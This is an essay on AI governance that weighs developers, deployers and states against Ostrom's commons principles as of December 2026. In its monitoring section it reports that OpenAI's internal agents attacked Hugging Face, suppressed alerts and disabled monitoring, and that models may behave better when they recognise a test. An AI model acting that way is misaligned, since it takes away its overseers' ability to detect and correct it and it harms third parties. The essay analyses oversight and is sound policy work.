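Developers take part in making the rules. Six companies agreed on the accord with the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If the group consists of the developers, the principle largely holds. But most of the people an accident could harm do not work for these companies. They can vote for legislators and, in some places, comment on draft rules, but no body lets them help decide how much risk a developer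 may take. Stern's version of the principle, which gives every affected party a part in making the rules, is far from met.

Trump would give the decision to one person. He said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). A president answers to voters and can act faster than an assembly. But only one country's voters choose him, he leaves office after a fixed term, and AI companies can lobby him. Crowe's life cycle of regulatory agencies applies equally to a president whose supporters have stopped paying attention.

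Employees are the other group with a say. In July 2026, AI company employees argued for pacing in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Anthropic's Dario Amodei did. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that such workers can influence what governments will not, because states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by restraining them. Skilled researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. In 2018, Google's employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

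Reis also notes signs that workers have resisted less in recent years. The company that employees want to restrain can dismiss them, and they often hold its shares. They lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the research. Like the guards of Valencia, they know where to look, but they do not answer to the public as those guards answered to the farmers.

Firms that use AI set their own rules for reviewing it, usually without consulting the customers or job applicants whom its decisions affect. The United States and China talk to each other while most other governments wait for the outcome. Kerry and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards. For military AI, though, they think wider consensus is impossible until the United States and China agree.

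### Monitoring

Developers moved further on monitoring in 2026 than on any of Ostrom's other principles. Earlier arrangements gave outsiders little independence. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

Outsiders also tended to get access late. The evaluation group Apollo Research objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI on models still in development, so a test of the finished product would have come too late. Oversight also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs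 a model. Even with better access, testing is limited because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

An exercise in early 2026 partly met these objections. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that developers used internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text.

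In September Amodei proposed placing evaluators permanently inside the labs, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun such work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and need no permission. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, also has employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

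OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff may not share customer data, privileged legal information or details of model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
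| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring | Focuses on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI lets these groups see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's agreement also lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge what its findings leave out.

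Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but thought the programme did not meet Altman's pledge,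 though it might satisfy the White House accord.

Anthropic's terms are closer to what Ostrom's principle requires, because METR can publish against the company's wishes. But Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, whereas Valencia's farmers could not dismiss a guard who had caught them. Scale is another problem. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He works for a company that sells security services, but his point about sampling is sound. If evaluators can examine one project in twenty, chosen at random, they have a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one dangerous project if there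 are ten, and a 5 per cent chance if there is only one. Sampling can therefore expose a company that is careless across many projects, but it would probably miss a single catastrophic mistake.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies are in an assurance game, having METR in both may be more useful than having it in only one, because a single trusted organisation could tell each company whether the other was keeping its safeguards. However, the published terms of the two programmes cover risk assessment and do not include verifying an agreement between rivals. American nuclear operators went further by having INPO rank every plant in front of all the chief executives.

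Governments have less access than the invited evaluators do. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028, which would oblige companies to give access that they now give by invitation.

Ostrom's principle also calls for users to monitor the resource itself, which for AI means knowing how dangerous the systems have become. The developers' own instruments have failed at this. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging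 Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosures that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Herders do not face this problem, because a pasture cannot interfere with their efforts to monitor it.

Deployers face hardly any outside monitoring, though the EU will require logs for high-risk uses. The United States and China have no right to inspect each other's laboratories, and neither can easily tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers.

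### Sanctions

The White House accord has no sanctions. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Embarrassment can be a useful first step, but INPO could also rely on insurers and a regulator.

The EU has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If the Commission discovered one breach in five, the expected fine would be at most $120 million, so a company that stood to gain more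 than that from skipping a safeguard could still expect to profit. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If Europe supplied a quarter of that company's sales, a year's exclusion would cost it $5 billion in revenue. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this threat is effective only while access to the market is worth more to the company than ignoring the rules.

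New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Its fines rise with repetition, as Ostrom's principle recommends, from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for later ones. But a company with sales of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Small fines worked in Castellón partly because neighbours could go further if a farmer kept breaking the rules. For a large developer, the equivalent pressure has to come from publicity or the prospect of worse consequences.

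On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking a judge to order changes in its practices, impose civil penalties and make it give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has tested the allegations yet. The suit came four months after the attack and may take years to resolve, so it cannot do what a small, immediate fine from a guard does.

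California's suit against OpenAI counts against the view that governments will never confront companies they depend on. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026) reports that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so California had a strong reason to be lenient, but it sued anyway.

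Deployers can already lose lawsuits if their systems cause harm, and the EU's postponed duties will carry fines. These sanctions can punish firms whose mistakes injure an identifiable person. They do little about the gradual loss of people who can check AI systems, since no single firm causes it. Nobody can fine the United States or China. Each could restrict trade with the other, but both have used trade restrictions in so many other disputes that a new one would not clearly be a punishment for unsafe AI.

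### Conflict resolution

Ostrom's principle calls for a quick and cheap place to settle disputes. Rival developers have no such place. If one lab suspects another of secretly resuming a training run that both had agreed to stop, their executives can telephone each other or the labs can go to court, which took 18 years in the West Basin. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for disputes, but it covers disagreements between OpenAI and its evaluators. Deployers can settle disputes with suppliers tolerably well through contracts, arbitration and the ordinary courts. A person who suspects that an unreviewed system rejected his loan application often lacks the evidence to start a challenge.

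Trump and Xi Jinping made a start in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI itself. The two presidents planned to develop the channel further at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November.

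The channel addresses the danger that one government will mistake an AI agent's break-in to its networks for a deliberate attack, since the two look much alike. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no such attack was under way. A government could use a hotline to give that assurance within minutes, but the other side would still have to believe it.

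The hotline's usefulness depends on details that the governments had not published by mid-November. The investor Stephen Wu asked in the same article whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the line. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify what happens after an alert. The hotline also provides no way to settle disputes. If one government used it to accuse the other of racing ahead, nobody would have the authority to judge the complaint.

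### The right to organise

The groups Ostrom studied needed a government that at least tolerated their rules. For rival companies, the main obstacle is competition law, and how much it restricts them depends largely on what they want to agree about.

Sharing technical information about threats is fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice said that companies could usually share data on cyber attacks without breaching competition law, provided they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI, but one that probably doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

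An agreement on pace is much riskier. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research ventures more leniently, but the firm thinks the Act offers only partial protection.

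Safety may not count as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the harm, and labs that justified a slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

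Officials have been sceptical about a special exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, thought so too, and invited labs with a specific concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's post, said the law does not forbid legitimate safety work.

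The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about an antitrust exemption, which most opposed. Many wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through letters in which the Justice Department reviews a proposed agreement in advance. One recalled industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the developers had already shown they could not be trusted to act on safety concerns, and preferred regulation. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not attribute the answers to individual experts, but their views match what officials from both parties have said.

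The companies disagree about the need for an antitrust waiver. Amodei has asked for a narrow one, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the safety talks then under way did not need one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a carve-out for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that the carve-out had become part of an annual defence bill. As described, it would not change the legal position of agreements on the pace of AI development.

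Assurances from officials also do not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses in American antitrust cases. Nine days after Amodei published his essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. Whatever the merits of such a suit, a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of one before its executives signed an agreement. Competition law also makes it harder for rivals to enforce an agreement, as the chemical companies found.

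Developers therefore have a fairly secure right to share safety information, but their right to agree on the pace of development is uncertain. Legal suspicion of such agreements is justified up to a point, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agreement protects the public or the signatories' profits. A legislature could remove the uncertainty by setting the limit itself, as the California court did when it made the West Basin agreement binding on Hawthorne. States can make treaties without anyone's permission. Trade associations of deployers are subject to the same law as developers, and can adopt common review standards with less legal risk than limits on output.

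### Nested rules

Like groundwater management around Los Angeles, AI oversight has several levels. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. At the national level, the United States has the voluntary accord and some pending bills. Asianet Newsable describes one Senate proposal that would require developers to adopt safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. The EU regulates both developers and deployers, and international bodies issue principles and technical standards.

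Kerry and colleagues defend a system of many overlapping bodies against proposals for a single world regulator. They argue that such a system can adapt faster, and that if one body fails, others remain. Differences between the bodies also act as natural experiments, so governments can copy what works. Ostrom and her colleagues defended parallel regimes in similar terms. Kerry and colleagues cite the internet, which independent organisations keep running without a central authority. They admit that its early security weaknesses had to be repaired later. This is a more serious drawback if the first failure does great harm.

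The argument for many parallel regimes depends on one regime's failure not harming the others, as when ten villages each manage their own fishery. If ten countries each have an independent 20 per cent chance of allowing an AI accident that harms the whole world, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. Variety between jurisdictions is an advantage for harms that stay within a country, such as unfair hiring software. But the risk of the gravest accidents depends most on the weakest jurisdiction, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to train its models in another.

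Higher levels can also undermine lower ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Developers reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, since fifty sets of reports would cost a great deal and might add little safety. But striking down state laws before Congress passes a national one would leave American developers with mostly voluntary oversight, much as Mawelle's fishermen lost their limit on nets when politicians overrode it.

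### Where the principles hold

These are the verdicts as of December 2026.

| Principle | Developers | Deployers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Partly: few companies, but open-weight models follow within months | No: any firm can join | Partly: two lead, but cannot keep others out |
| Fit and fair shares | No: nobody has agreed how to share the cost of slowing | Partly: EU duties depend on the use, but start late | No: the leader gives up more |
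| Collective choice | Partly: companies take part, the public hardly does | No: firms decide for those affected | Partly: two governments negotiate and the rest wait |
| Monitoring | Partly: outside evaluators have entered two labs by invitation | No: almost nobody checks | No: neither side can inspect the other |
| Graduated sanctions | Partly: EU and state penalties, an unenforceable national accord | Partly: lawsuits now, EU fines later | No: nobody can impose them |
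| Conflict resolution | No: only private talks and slow courts | Partly: contracts and courts | Partly: a hotline without published procedures |
| Right to organise | Partly: secure for sharing information, doubtful for pace | Partly: secure for common standards | Yes |
| Nested rules | Partly: several levels, poorly connected | Partly: mainly in the EU | No: talks, but no institution above them |
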